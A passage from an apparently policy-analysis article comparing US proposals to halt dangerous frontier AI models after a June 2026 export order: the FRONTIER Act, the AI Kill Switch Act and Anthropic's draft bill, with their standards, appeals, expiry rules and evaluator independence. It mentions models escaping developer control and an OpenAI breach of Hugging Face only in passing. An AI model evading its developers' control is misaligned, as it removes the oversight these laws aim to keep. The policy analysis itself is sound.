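| | June 2026 export order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
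|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary | A judge, at the government's request |
| Standard | A risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A "present or impending" risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
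| Evidence | None published | A written finding for a final order, plus a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for one | The Secretary's own determination | Enough to persuade the judge |
| Duration | No announced end date | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No end date | Presumably up to the judge |
| Appeal | Constitutional claims, and claims that Commerce had no power to act | A hearing within the department, then the courts | A request to reconsider, then an appeals court | Presumably an ordinary appeal |
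| Can officials dictate the fix? | Not expressly | Yes, in writing | Partly, since they can order any "proportionate" action | Unclear |

The FRONTIER Act would have improved on the June order by requiring officials to state what made a model dangerous and what conditions would end the order, and to lift it once the developer met them. If the developer could remove the danger by changing something, officials would have to describe the change in the order. They could also make a ban apply only while the model lacked a specified safeguard. Officials may have had informal influence over a filter in June. The Act would have made such influence open and given the developer a document to contest.

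At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove there was enough evidence for it. In June, that information would have included whatever the NSA had found. But the Secretary could choose a hearing officer to run the hearing, so the developer would still be arguing its case inside the department that had acted against it.

The bill protects developers less when time is short. Before issuing a temporary order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum period for this, so officials could argue that the 90 minutes Anthropic says it had in June were enough. A developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. No court can review the temporary order until the Secretary has made it final, unless the developer claims that the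 law is unconstitutional. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill the dispute could have ended before a court could review it.

The word "imminent" also restricts the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is unlikely to happen for years, so a Secretary could apply the definition to almost any model that posed a serious enough risk.

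The bill would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not go back to export controls for that reason. But officials could give another reason. In his June letter, Lutnick reportedly cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a court might accept this as a separate ground. The bill expressly lets developers challenge an order that evades its procedure, but it does not mention customers such as Legion.

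The bill's definition of danger could also have hurt Anthropic in June. It excludes information that people can find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. Anthropic's main defence was that other models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic could still have argued that the flaws were already public, or that help available from several other products was not special to Fable 5.

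The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with models that escape their developers' control. It would probably not have covered the June case, since nobody has reported that Amazon's technique harmed anyone. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would be considered denied. The developer could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. But the order would have no expiry date, so if the department did nothing, the model could stay offline until a court intervened.

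### Is Anthropic's draft too weak?

Many safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today, and that passing a weak law could prevent a stronger one.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft have nearly the same thresholds, since both require a risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to convince a judge first. The draft also relies on evaluators who only need to register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The FRONTIER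 Act would require evaluators to have a licence that could be revoked.

Hashim is probably right that going to court first would be slower than sending an export control letter, which took officials an afternoon. But such a letter rests on uncertain law and formally applies only to foreigners. A clear legal power that requires a judge's approval might stop a dangerous model more reliably than one whose legality a developer could challenge. Federal judges can also act fast by issuing a temporary restraining order, usually lasting up to 14 days, without hearing the other side.

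The critics have a better argument when they compare the draft with what Anthropic said in June. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the company's framework. But the reported draft covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, and leaves out automated AI research. Amodei wrote in his essay of "unacceptable risks", which is a lower bar than an imminent disaster on this scale. A company that expects AI research to be automated would have good reason to want officials to act before a disaster is imminent.

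Anthropic's leaked AI bill would override some state laws. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive. Anthropic has since promised to change at least the override provision, saying the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws it targets.

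### The Senate and the next Congress

The Senate has made less progress. Opponents blocked a bill on safety reviews there on 29 September. Earlier that month, Semafor reported that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were preparing another bill, the only one Semafor thought had a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If it covered only those risks, it would leave out hacking, the subject of the June order.

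Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation is now much more likely. But a law limiting Trump's own officials would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors may help, as may developers who would prefer written rules to another letter.

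Congress can investigate without the president's consent. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing to set up a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. Such a committee could demand the risk evaluation behind the June order, the three letters and the text of the voluntary framework. The administration might claim privilege over some of these papers, and a court fight could take years. Anthropic's engineers and executives could also testify, and they may know what officials asked for in the classifier.

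### Separating the testers from the officials who act

The proposals differ in how far they separate the people who assess a model from the people who can stop it. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verification organisations would assess developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The White House Accord places no comparable duty on its auditors.

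These organisations could lose their licences if a model they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless they had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored them. They would not lose a licence for demanding a useless filter, so they would have a reason to be strict. But the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits if a disaster happens, and a small market could leave them dependent on a few rich clients. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year, which would at least make such dependence easier to see.

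The testers would be outside government, but a Commerce Department under secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would license them and write the rules, and the Secretary would issue the orders. The Secretary must consult the under secretary, who cannot block an order, so a Secretary could again act against a model that the department's own experts thought safe.

In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House might create an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That authority is a private organisation funded by the brokers it oversees. It can fine or expel them, and a government regulator supervises it. A similar body for AI could afford expert staff, but it would depend for funding on the companies it was supposed to discipline.

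Giving the final decision to another department, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, would keep officials from judging a filter they had helped design, but the president would still direct both departments, and only a judge is outside that chain of command. A workable compromise would let an agency stop a model for a few days in an emergency, then require a judge's approval to continue. The agency could act quickly against a real danger, and a developer in Anthropic's position would not have to choose between suing and negotiating, because the government would have to go to court to keep the model stopped.

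### Orders that expire

When an order has an expiry date, officials have to justify renewing it. Without one, they can keep the order in place by doing nothing, and the developer has to persuade them to lift it. The FRONTIER Act requires a new finding, based on current facts, for every 90-day renewal, and a developer can challenge each renewal in court.

However, officials can make renewal routine. Presidents have to renew national emergencies every year, and they have renewed the one over Iran since 1979. Requiring new facts should make this harder with AI models, particularly because competitors' models improve quickly. A capability that only one model has in June may be common by September, and banning that model would then no longer protect anyone.

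Expiry dates also do little about pressure that works quickly. Anthropic trained a new classifier within 18 days, when even a 45-day order would have had almost four weeks left to run. If officials agree to end an order early in return for a stricter filter, the filter stays in place after the order ends, so it would need its own review date.

### Investigating after the event

The United States already has an agency that investigates transport accidents but cannot regulate anyone, the National Transportation Safety Board. It determines the probable cause of a crash and makes recommendations, which the Transportation Department must answer within 90 days. The board does not approve aircraft, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. Congress made it fully independent of the department in 1974 so that it could criticise the department's decisions.

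A similar board for AI could have examined Amazon's technique, the old safeguards and the evidence officials had in June, then reported whether the technique unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. That finding would have come too late to help Anthropic's customers, but officials might prepare a better case for an order if they knew someone would check it. Developers would also have to be more careful about calling a flaw narrow.

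Speed would be a problem, because the board's full investigations often take more than a year, and an AI company may have replaced the model several times by then. But the board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and METR and Redwood Research analysed OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face within about six weeks. An AI board could likewise publish the facts early and its conclusions later.

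A review body would also need the power to obtain documents, and independence that a new administration could not easily remove. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, had neither. It relied on companies' cooperation, but in 2024 it still published a severe report on a Chinese breach of officials' email, blaming avoidable errors at Microsoft. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.
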